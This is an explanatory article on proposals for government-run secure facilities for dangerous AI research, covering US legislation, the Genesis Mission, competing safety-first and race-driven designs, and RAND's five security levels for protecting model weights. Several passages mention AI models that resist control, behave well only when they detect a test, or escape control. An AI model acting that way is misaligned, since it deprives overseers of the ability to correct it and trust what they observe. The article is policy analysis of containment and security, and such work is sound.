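# Government-run secure facilities for high-risk AI research: security, compartmentalisation and disclosure

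## What a government-run secure facility for AI research would be

A government-run secure facility for AI research is a site that a state builds, guards and controls for research on AI systems too dangerous, or too useful to a rival state, for an ordinary company office. The state restricts which people, devices and data can enter or leave, much as it would at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Researchers and officials, most of them American, have proposed versions ranging from tighter security at a company's own data centre to a single national project under government direction. As of December 2026, the American and British governments already test AI models, and American agencies also buy and host them, but companies still train the most capable ones.

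### What the site would guard

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest current level of general capability. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its maker's permission. Developers also have algorithmic secrets, which are the methods and know-how used to build a model. The weights are a large file, but an algorithmic secret may fit on a page or in one person's memory, so a building that prevents the weights from being taken out may do little to stop employees from leaving with secrets they remember.

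The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919), a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, defines "technology theft" to include the theft of weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights", whether by hacking, by insiders or through a model's public interface.

The remaining terms come from government secrecy. Classified information is information that a government restricts by law because its release could harm national security. A security clearance is an official finding, after investigation, that a person may receive such information. To see a particular piece of it, the holder must also need it for their work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill on the American spy agencies, applies both requirements to AI companies, using "cleared industry personnel" to mean employees with a clearance and "a demonstrated need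 to know".

A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building that the US government has accredited for handling certain intelligence secrets. An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside world. SCIFs and air gaps are often used together, but neither guarantees security. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute, points out that classified nuclear weapons systems are on air-gapped networks but are still not immune to cyberattack, and that the unclassified research systems around them are much easier to reach.

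### Which research counts as most dangerous

The proposals rarely cover all AI research. The first candidate is training models beyond known capability levels, because nobody can say beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. Another is testing for weapons and hacking ability, because a good test is designed to bring out the ability that people fear. A third is automating AI research, in which models build their successors. Some researchers also want to study models that may resist control, for instance by behaving well only when they detect a test.

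H.R. 3919 covers advanced AI whose theft would, in the judgement of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), pose a grave threat to national security. The NSA is the US agency that intercepts communications, breaks codes and protects government systems. The bill's examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, cyber offence, autonomy, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Most of the research that worries people would fall inside that list. But the bill's definition is based only on the harm that theft would cause. A model that resists its operators is a hazard even if nobody steals it, and a training run can go wrong even in a perfectly secure facility.

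These kinds of work also need very different buildings. Testing needs the least. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes four government experts in an Edwardian office building on Parliament Square in London who used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. Training a frontier model needs a whole data centre with its own power supply. Studying a model that may resist control needs access to its weights and enough isolation to contain a failed experiment. The automation of AI research is probably the hardest to relocate, because it is part of a developer's everyday engineering and has no obvious boundary to secure.

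### Four degrees of government involvement

The arrangement with the least government involvement is a company site built to government standards. The company owns the land, the machines and the model weights, and its own employees do the research. The government writes the security requirements, checks that the company meets them, and may give some of the staff security clearances. The requirements could use the scale from SL1 to SL5 that the research organisation RAND drew up for protecting model weights.

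At a government testing site, officials examine models that companies built elsewhere. The government owns the laboratory and employs the testers, but the company keeps the weights and decides how much to show them, so the testers can report a danger but cannot prevent the training run that produced it.

A government enclave takes in selected dangerous experiments while ordinary development continues elsewhere. The state owns the site, and company researchers might bring in a model, run the experiment under guard and leave the results there. The United States already has a legal structure for this in its national laboratories. Nearly all of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The department owns the land and buildings and sets the goals, while a university, company or consortium runs each laboratory under contract and employs the scientists,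 who are not civil servants.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. But a laboratory run by a contractor can recruit from the same pool as industry. The legal category for such a laboratory is the federally funded research and development centre, which an agency sponsors and an outside body manages, as the California Institute of Technology manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, which the Federation calls a significant length of time in AI. The Federation proposes a laboratory that measures and evaluates models, but an enclave for dangerous experiments could use the same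 legal form. It would face the same delay unless it moved into an existing laboratory.

The most far-reaching option is a centralised project, a single government-directed effort that replaces or absorbs the competing frontier developers. Its ownership is an open question, since a state could buy the companies, direct them by contract or found a new body. Most of the staff would have to be people who already build frontier models, because hardly anyone else knows how, and they would need security clearances.

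The arrangements differ most in who can stop an experiment. At a company site, the managers can, while a government inspector can at most object that security is inadequate. In an enclave, the sponsoring agency can, but only for work that someone has agreed to bring there. In a centralised project, the government alone makes the decision and bears the blame for it.

### What exists in December 2026

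The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, published in the Federal Register, describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and sets out to use AI to speed up science. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Containing dangerous models is not among them, so the mission resembles the beginning of a secure AI facility in its buildings and computers but not in its purpose.

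The Genesis Mission does have a lot of hardware and money. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year, and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners. The fact sheet uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, apparently to mean AI in general. The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, is running at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers in November 2026, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*.

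It is not always obvious who owns such machines, even at a government laboratory. Oak Ridge's head of computing told GovCIO Media & Research that the arrangement with the chipmaker AMD was "a true co-investment model" (*Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*). Argonne, near Chicago, is developing two more systems, Solstice and Equinox, with Nvidia and Oracle. Both are at an early stage, according to *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing facility, ALCF.

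Most of this is open science, except for the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency will focus on classified AI development and advanced model capabilities within the mission. The public can see least of this work, but if a government enclave is forming anywhere in the programme, it is presumably there.

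The laboratories already work with AI companies at their secure sites. CSIS reports that Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. This is physically close to an enclave, but the scientists use the models as tools, while the proposed enclaves would treat them as the hazard under study. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department is deploying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, across its laboratories. These agents are also used as tools rather than studied as hazards.

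Commercial AI clouds are also moving into accredited buildings. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest developers, and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would put CoreWeave's platform inside SCIFs for American intelligence and defence agencies. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave provides the platform, while Leidos handles accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. On this account, clearance is the scarce resource, not chips. The deal suggests that a private firm can operate modern AI hardware under classified conditions, which matters for any plan to harden company sites. It does not show that a developer could do frontier research under those conditions, because the customers are agencies that want to use models.

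Britain has the best-known government testing site. Its AI Security Institute has £360 million in government funding and employs about 100 people, including staff from the intelligence agencies and from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The Star puts the 2026 budget of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company held back from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute has the same limits as any testing site: it has no regulatory power, companies do not tell it how they train their models, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and firms.

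In the United States, the NSA has taken a key role in a voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA also depends on those companies for its own work. Two months earlier, parts of the agency lost access to an Anthropic model during a supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

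Public evidence suggests that the United States government does not train frontier models at a site of its own. The clearest example is Genesis-Science-1, the Energy Department's first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). It will be a language model in the trillion-parameter class, and the department presents it as a joint effort with its laboratories. According to the partner company's announcement, Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee secured the computing power and handles the training, while the government's scientists choose problems, supply data and judge the results. The Department of Energy (2026) has also invited universities, companies and other laboratories to contribute data and tests, which makes the project far more open than a sealed facility would be.

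Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that the other model supplier, the start-up Reflection AI, would provide models to all 17 laboratories and use the department's computers for the work. Reflection had not released a frontier model at that point.

The laboratories want to hold model weights themselves. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to run a model on site, keep one version for years and avoid permanent dependence on a company's servers. It adds that a laboratory holding the weights still needs permissions, isolated test environments and audit logs, and that the model will not get blanket access to the department's systems. These controls are a modest form of containment, which the department designed to keep scientific work in order.

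Money is probably part of the explanation. A 2025 law gave the department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry, according to CSIS. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that creating one industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the full $150 million might pay for only one attempt. A secret programme remains possible, because a classified training run in the United States, China or elsewhere would not appear in fact sheets or press announcements. Even the public evidence is thin for governments other than the American and British ones.

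### The clause that did not become law

Congress came close to asking for a plan. H.R. 3919, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the House in June 2025, told the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft by foreign states and other well-resourced thieves. The agency had to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in building or overseeing advanced AI. It then had to describe a "hypothetical initiative" to build such systems in a "highly secure governmental environment", and to consider at least:

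- cybersecurity and the protection of model weights
- insider threats, including the vetting and clearance of staff
- control over access to the site and its systems
- counterintelligence
- emergency plans

That list is a reasonable outline of what a secure facility would involve. The bill called only for a description, and it expressly provided that the search for those security levels did not authorise any regulation. It would still have given Congress an official design within 270 days, with a public version.

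The bill went to the House Intelligence Committee the day it was introduced, and the legislation tracker congress.wiki (2025) showed no further action five months later. Congress instead passed section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The House and Senate intelligence committees negotiated the intelligence part of that act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*.

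Section 6601 keeps the defensive half of the idea but drops the government-built project and the question of when security would require one. Its text, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025), orders the NSA to identify weaknesses in advanced AI, work out which parts of the supply chain would help an adversary, and publish guidance. It is broader than the earlier bill in covering sabotage as well as theft, but narrower in most other respects. It counts only nation-states as adversaries. H.R. 3919 required the NSA to interview experts and visit the places where companies develop AI, whereas under section 6601 the agency "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis". Section 6601 also sets no deadline.

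The intelligence bills for 2027 have not clearly revived the proposal for a government-built project. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported its version in May 2026 with eleven sections on AI, and none of their headings mentions such a project. The closest provision is section 704, under which the NSA would run a secure test-bed where outside researchers could examine companies' models before release, with the companies' consent. The site would be fairly open, since researchers could publish their findings except where doing so would reveal classified or proprietary information.

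The House version is harder to interpret. The House Intelligence Committee passed it in July in a closed-door session (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). The committee (2026) announced that the bill would "codify and expand the role" of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the office assigned to write the playbook under H.R. 3919. That wording could cover a revived planning clause or a larger budget for publishing guidance.

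## The case for government hosting, and the case against it

H.R. 3919, a bill from June 2025, would have required the NSA to describe a government-built AI project. By then, people outside government had drawn up at least half a dozen plans for one. The plans all call for a guarded site but agree on little else. Some are meant to ensure that dangerous experiments happen slowly and under supervision, while others are meant to help the United States reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before China does. This difference in purpose affects most of the design.

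### Proposals that start from safety

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, brought the idea to a wide readership in April 2023 with a Financial Times essay on what he called "God-like AI". Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises the essay as a plea for more safety research, cooperation between companies and some government oversight. Hogarth used the image of an "island", which was more a metaphor than a plan. A blog post, *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best Approach* (2023), describes it as a place where developers could experiment with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, under control and supervision. By October Hogarth was chairing the British government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

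A month after the essay, Samuel Hammond published a plan, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), which sorts research into three tiers, much like the safety levels for biology laboratories. Green work uses or extends existing models, and companies could carry on with it undisturbed. Orange work builds models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Companies doing it would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the models' weights private. Red work, which includes the largest training runs, is the equivalent of "gain of function" research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Companies could do red work only in air-gapped data centres that the government owns.

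Officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency would oversee all this, compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety, and let academic researchers study the internals of large models. The enclave would have the legal power to require that work be done inside it. Hammond expected the thresholds to move, and they would have had to, because every frontier model of late 2026 is far beyond GPT-4 and the original orange tier would cover all of them.

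Miotti (2023) and two co-authors made the most restrictive proposal, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only facility in the world allowed to build advanced AI models.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, outlines a gentler multinational version. He calls it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of expensive machines. A growing coalition of companies and countries would first build chips and data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It would then pool its safety research and agree on a plan, and only then combine its computing power to train systems well beyond human ability. Brundage wants the project to be civilian and fairly public. He argues that heavy secrecy would shut out useful criticism and look to everyone else like an attempt to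 race ahead.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, rejects the CERN comparison because frontier AI, unlike particle physics, has a great deal of military use. Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. Allied countries would help pay for the project, companies would build the systems and profit from them, and American agencies would guard the computers on American soil. The allies would have a say, but the United States would probably make the final decisions. The partnership would begin with one pilot training run and absorb the remaining private projects only if things went well.

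### Proposals that start from a race

The best-known of these is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It is mainly a forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government AGI project, with a few hundred researchers working from a SCIF at a secure location. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's, rather than simply be seized by the state. He thought the mood in Washington would shift in about 2026 or 2027. Congress' decision in December 2025 to drop even a planning clause suggests that it had not shifted by then, although the forecast could still come true.

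In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Three months later the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both statements.

The commission left the design to others. Harris and Harris (2025) proposed one in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, after more than 100 interviews with special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, data centre builders and others. The Energy Department would supervise the project but leave daily operations to others, because most of the specialists they asked, including some inside government, thought the government would run them badly. Private investors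 would pay for making the models more capable, in return for profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control of the AI systems and oversight. The split is partly due to the scale of private spending. Harris and Harris estimate that the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending for 2025, mostly on AI, is about $300 billion, equal to almost a fifth of all federal discretionary spending.

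Each camp addresses the other's concern. Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China partly so that the project can use some of it for safety, and Harris and Harris want the United States to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all. The proposals differ on what else the site would do. Harris and Harris would first delay China's progress, then secure American research, and only then push towards superintelligence. They think no version of the project can work without an offensive counterintelligence team that acts against adversaries from the first day. Brundage also puts security before capability, but he proposes no such team and wants outside scientists to study the models.

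Racing also changes the physical protection a project needs. If saboteurs wreck its data centre, a racing project must either fall behind or move its weights to a less secure one, so protecting the weights from theft also requires protecting the data centre from destruction. A project that is not racing can store the weights securely and wait. Harris and Harris concede this in a footnote and credit the point to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. A safety-first site should therefore be easier to defend than a racing one that holds the same models.

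### Companies and state thieves

The race proposals rest mainly on the risk of theft. The argument is that foreign intelligence services will make frontier weights a top target, and that no company can hold out against a first-rate service, but a government could if it controlled the site. Aschenbrenner thinks that this alone justifies a government project, because a company's safety precautions are worthless once someone else has the model. Harris and Harris add that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies do, so a breakthrough in California could reach the Chinese military before the American one.

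Company security does look weak against such an attacker, but the government could improve it without owning the site. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the state could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A merged project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with. It would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner, and if it grew large enough, its staff and buildings might give attackers more ways in than the separate companies had. Forethought concludes that merging would probably do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger reason to try.

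Belfield explains why companies will not adopt the strictest measures alone. The measures slow research and drive off staff, and some, such as excluding foreign nationals, may be unlawful discrimination unless the government demands them. This is a good argument for rules that bind all competitors at once, but such rules would only produce company sites built to government standards. The case for government hosting needs a further premise, and the best candidate is Harris and Harris's claim that passive defence fails without counterattack. Companies should not run offensive operations against China, but a state could run them just as well for a private site as for its own.

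### Competition and precautions

A firm that delays a model for safety bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Belfield makes this point by arguing that companies do not have to bear the costs their risks impose on outsiders, whereas a national or allied project would. A former OpenAI researcher made a blunter argument about security to Harris and Harris. The researcher guessed that the company's leaders know China has probably penetrated it, expect a minor penalty at most, and would lose their chance at power and glory if better security made them fall behind.

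Forethought argues that competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and they have a reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Regulation could restrain the worst behaviour, and teams inside a merged project might race each other anyway. The argument about customers is the weakest of these, since customers would never notice the faults that matter most in a frontier model. But the leading design for a government project would also keep some of the commercial pressure, because under Harris and Harris's funding plan investors would still pay for capability and expect a return.

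### What governments know that companies do not

The argument that government hosting gives access to classified knowledge sounds plausible, but it is the least developed of these arguments. Officials who design nuclear weapons can tell which of a model's answers would really help a bomb-maker, but secrecy law stops them from explaining this to a company tester without clearance. Harris and Harris apply the same reasoning to sabotage and spying. They report that hostile states' methods are more advanced than data centre builders can know, and even the standards for shielding computers against eavesdropping on their electromagnetic emissions are classified. They want the project to include a unit that can use classified intelligence to weigh AI progress against control and security.

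Sharing classified knowledge with a company is usually easier than moving its research into a government facility. Cleared officials can put classified questions to the company's model, and cleared engineers can build to a classified standard, while the company still owns everything. But officials also lack knowledge that companies have. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people, in government and in the laboratories, that companies' policy teams filter what officials learn about the research. If the government hosted the work, its officials could ask the researchers directly. A legal duty to report, with protection for whistleblowers, might achieve much of that at less expense.

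### Studying dangerous models before the market builds them

Hammond's argument applies most directly to research. Hammond wants the state to train models far beyond what is currently economical, including some that it has reason to believe are dangerous. Hammond reasons that training gets cheaper every year, so somebody will eventually build any given model. Capability has grown with the amount of computing, so a government willing to overpay today could see years in advance what the market will later produce. Companies also have little commercial reason to train a deliberately bad model, or one that performs worse but is easier to understand.

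The experiment would create the very system that people fear. Hammond admits this risk but argues that if controlling such a system is as hard as the pessimists believe, either humanity is lost anyway or the project will produce hard evidence for shutting the research down. This argument doesn't account for the possibility that the danger depends on timing. A model that would escape control this year might be manageable after five more years of safety research, in which case the mistake would be building it early. Brundage's sequence, which puts safety work before scaling, rests on a similar assumption.

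The economics of the proposal have also worsened. Hammond compared an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's cost of $24 billion in 2023 money, which he called pocket change for Washington. Two years later the big cloud companies were spending about $24 billion every month, so a government would now have to spend more to gain years of foresight.

The more modest half of the idea is more convincing. Hammond cites an experiment in which OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got an explanation that accounted for at least 80% of their behaviour. A public laboratory that worked on this gap in understanding, or trained small models to misbehave, would not have to outspend anyone.

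### Slowing down

A developer with a long lead has time to stop and check. Brundage gives this as one of the main practical reasons to merge projects, since several companies now have similar abilities and none has time to spare, whereas one project far ahead of the rest could slow down. Forethought similarly describes a paradox in which speeding up American development might reduce racing, because a bigger lead leaves more time to pause later.

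For this to work, the merger must lengthen the lead, and the people in charge must be willing to use it up. Forethought doubts both. Pooling the chips would help, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow progress, and China might merge its own developers or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the government had justified the project to the public as a way to beat China, pausing at the critical moment would be politically harder than before.

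That second doubt applies much more strongly to a project built for racing than to one built for safety. The commission's wording leaves no obvious room for a pause. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this difficulty. He imagines officials who want three more months to resolve some worrying safety measurements, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government project would cope, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

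Belfield's allied version could more plausibly hold a long lead, since the United States and its allies make nearly all of the most advanced chips and could reserve them for the project. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements, though the low ranking for feasibility is easy to believe.

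### Concentration of power

Aschenbrenner argues that the risk of concentrated power favours the project, because a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies already put their most dangerous weapons under elected leaders, courts and military law, and nobody proposes giving several companies nuclear arsenals as a check on the Pentagon. Harris and Harris also want safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person can use the technology unchecked.

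The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for dividing control over AI. As Gibbons explains, the American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit that authority for first use, and most Americans are uncomfortable with the policy, according to polls. Gibbons compares the president's position with that of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who each make consequential decisions about releasing models. A government project would transfer such decisions to an office with more legitimacy, but it would not necessarily divide them among more people.

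Forethought thinks merging AI developers into a single project would make matters worse. It would remove rival developers with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. It would also end the competition that makes companies sell good models cheaply to everybody, so the rest of the world's AI would be weaker relative to the project's. And it would tie the one remaining developer closely to the government, which would raise the risk that a small group uses the project to seize power.

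One remedy is to write limits into the project's charter, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Brundage argues that society can keep the machines in one place and still spread the power over them, for instance by having randomly chosen people make some of the decisions. Forethought replies that such limits are policies that whoever controls the project could reverse, whereas competing companies limit each other to survive. Forethought does not object to every form of joint project, since its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a multinational version.

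The paper, which describes itself as a rough research note, concludes that a single Western project is "probably net bad". It lists what would change that conclusion: evidence that the government could secure one project but not several, that regulation would fail to restrain the companies, or that China would not speed up. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of the authors' colleagues do. Someone who thinks catastrophe much more likely, and who doubts that the state can secure several companies at once, could accept nearly all of the analysis and still favour a single project.

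Forethought also disputes Aschenbrenner's central claim that a government project is inevitable. It argues that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that two could split the market and both cover their costs as long as revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If one developer began to pull away, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. A worried government could also use contracts and partnerships instead. This last disagreement is partly about wording, since Aschenbrenner's joint venture would itself be a partnership, and the main dispute is over whether there will be one developer or several.

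### How rival states might react

According to Belfield, a state that expects to lose the race has three choices: accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten harm, with measures ranging from sanctions and cyberattacks to blockades and military strikes. It would also know about the project. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the electricity consumption would be impossible to hide, so Harris and Harris expect China both to speed up its own work and to sabotage the project.

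They do not think this counts against the project, because they believe China is already going nearly as fast as it can. Their evidence includes a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices, and reports that the developer DeepSeek took away some employees' passports. This evidence is rather thin, because both could happen in a country that treats AI as an important industry but could still do much more in an emergency.

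Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, fear that such a project would start a contest in which China has the advantage. Progress depends on huge amounts of construction and electricity, and by their figures China is expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States and planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

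Bringing in allies might lower the danger. A government would struggle to persuade several other countries and companies to join a secret first strike, so a rival would have less reason to fear one. Belfield suggests that the partners could also show the rival redacted safety assessments. Agreement with the rival itself seems harder to reach, as Harris and Harris found no national security professional who took cooperation with China or Russia seriously.

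The original Manhattan Project also shows that a race can rest on a mistaken belief about a rival. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), American scientists and officials rushed to build the bomb largely because they feared a German one, but Hitler had decided in June 1942 against a similar rush. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy also suppressed dissent from scientists who had doubts. A secret AI project that relied on secret estimates of China's progress could make the same mistake, and few people would be able to correct it.

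### Procurement, the nuclear analogy and the Apollo alternative

Even a well-designed project might be slow. Belfield notes that the F-35 programme, which he uses as a model, is notorious for cost and schedule overruns. He also expects that a pilot would have to order the next generation of chips because industry would already have bought the current one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the wartime atomic bomb effort also had delays. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and when the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored their report for months. Brundage says a CERN for AI could become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy, and wants a plan for closing it in place before it starts.

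The government controlled the nuclear field in the 1940s. Poneman (2024) observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that with AI, the main actors, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector. Under nuclear law, private companies may build parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one. For this reason, Aschenbrenner calls his own scheme unprecedentedly private for a technology of this kind.

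Gibbons finds a deeper mismatch between nuclear weapons and AI in how they cause harm. A launch order kills people directly, whereas a company releases a model to millions of users and the damage comes later, from those who misuse it. A guarded site can therefore protect the public from a model only while the model stays there, and companies build models to sell them. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, is suspicious of historical analogies in general because they tend to console. Comparing AI to the nuclear arms race, for example, is reassuring because people survived the arms race. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, would use the Human Genome Project as the analogy for AI instead of the bomb.

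Chessen and Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, would replace the Manhattan Project with Apollo as the model for a national AGI programme. Each cost about 0.4% of American national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one device, while Apollo was a public, civilian programme whose technology spread through the economy. They argue that AGI will be useful in countless fields, so the country that applies it best will gain more than the country that invents it first. Their programme would fund education, safety research, alternative technical approaches, shared data and a large expansion of electricity supply. They also expect secrecy to reduce public trust, and give nuclear power as an example. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet fear and its association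 with weapons held it back.

This answers the commission persuasively but Hammond less completely. Chessen and Martell agree that expensive models need protection from theft and that someone must test them for threats to national security, but they do not say where a dangerous experiment should take place. An open national programme could include a small closed site for the few experiments that need one.

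### The debate in 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies doubted whether their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic said that this alone would not make a model safe.

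These fears change the purpose of hosting. Much of the existing system, including the test-bed in the Senate's intelligence bill, is for examining models before their release. A model that a company never releases could miss such a check, yet spies could still steal it from an ordinary company's data centre, or it might do harm there on its own. The arguments for government hosting based on theft and early study both apply fully to such a model.

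The fears have also fed a demand for public ownership, which insiders had raised before. While Harris and Harris were researching an earlier report, published in March 2024, a researcher took one of them aside during a laboratory tour and asked them to recommend nationalisation, which the pair considered extreme at the time. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) now makes the case publicly and from the left, citing Coxon and Hubinger. He wants the state to take the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a law on directing industry. In Canada, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) calls for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

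Belfield had set out in 2024 why nationalisation was unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political resistance. Technology firms also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, so removing their hopes of profit from AI might crash the stock market. Ackerman's refusal to pay avoids the cost of purchase but increases both the resistance and the risk of a crash.

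Ackerman wants to take power from a few very rich owners, and he also objects to their industry embedding itself within the security state. A sealed laboratory under the Pentagon or the NSA would give the state ownership of the technology but also strengthen the institutions he distrusts, so he should not be counted as a supporter of Aschenbrenner's position.

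## Protecting the site, its networks and the model weights

The staff of a sealed laboratory, whoever owned it, would have to stop foreign intelligence services from copying the model weights inside. Security specialists usually rate how well a site can do this on a scale from SL1 to SL5, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

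### The five levels and the 38 routes

RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand, then lists the minimum measures such a system would need. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, an ordinary cloud provider |
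| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, weights encrypted even while in use, device bans |
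| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone, protection equal to that of top secret intelligence |

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state hackers know of many software flaws that nobody else does and could use them to defeat several layers at once.

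The levels are based on a catalogue of 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are AI-specific attacks, access to isolated networks or to signals that leak from equipment, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. The routes range from guessing a password to a military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, and judged that eight were probably feasible only for states. Strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another, so a site with perfect software can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

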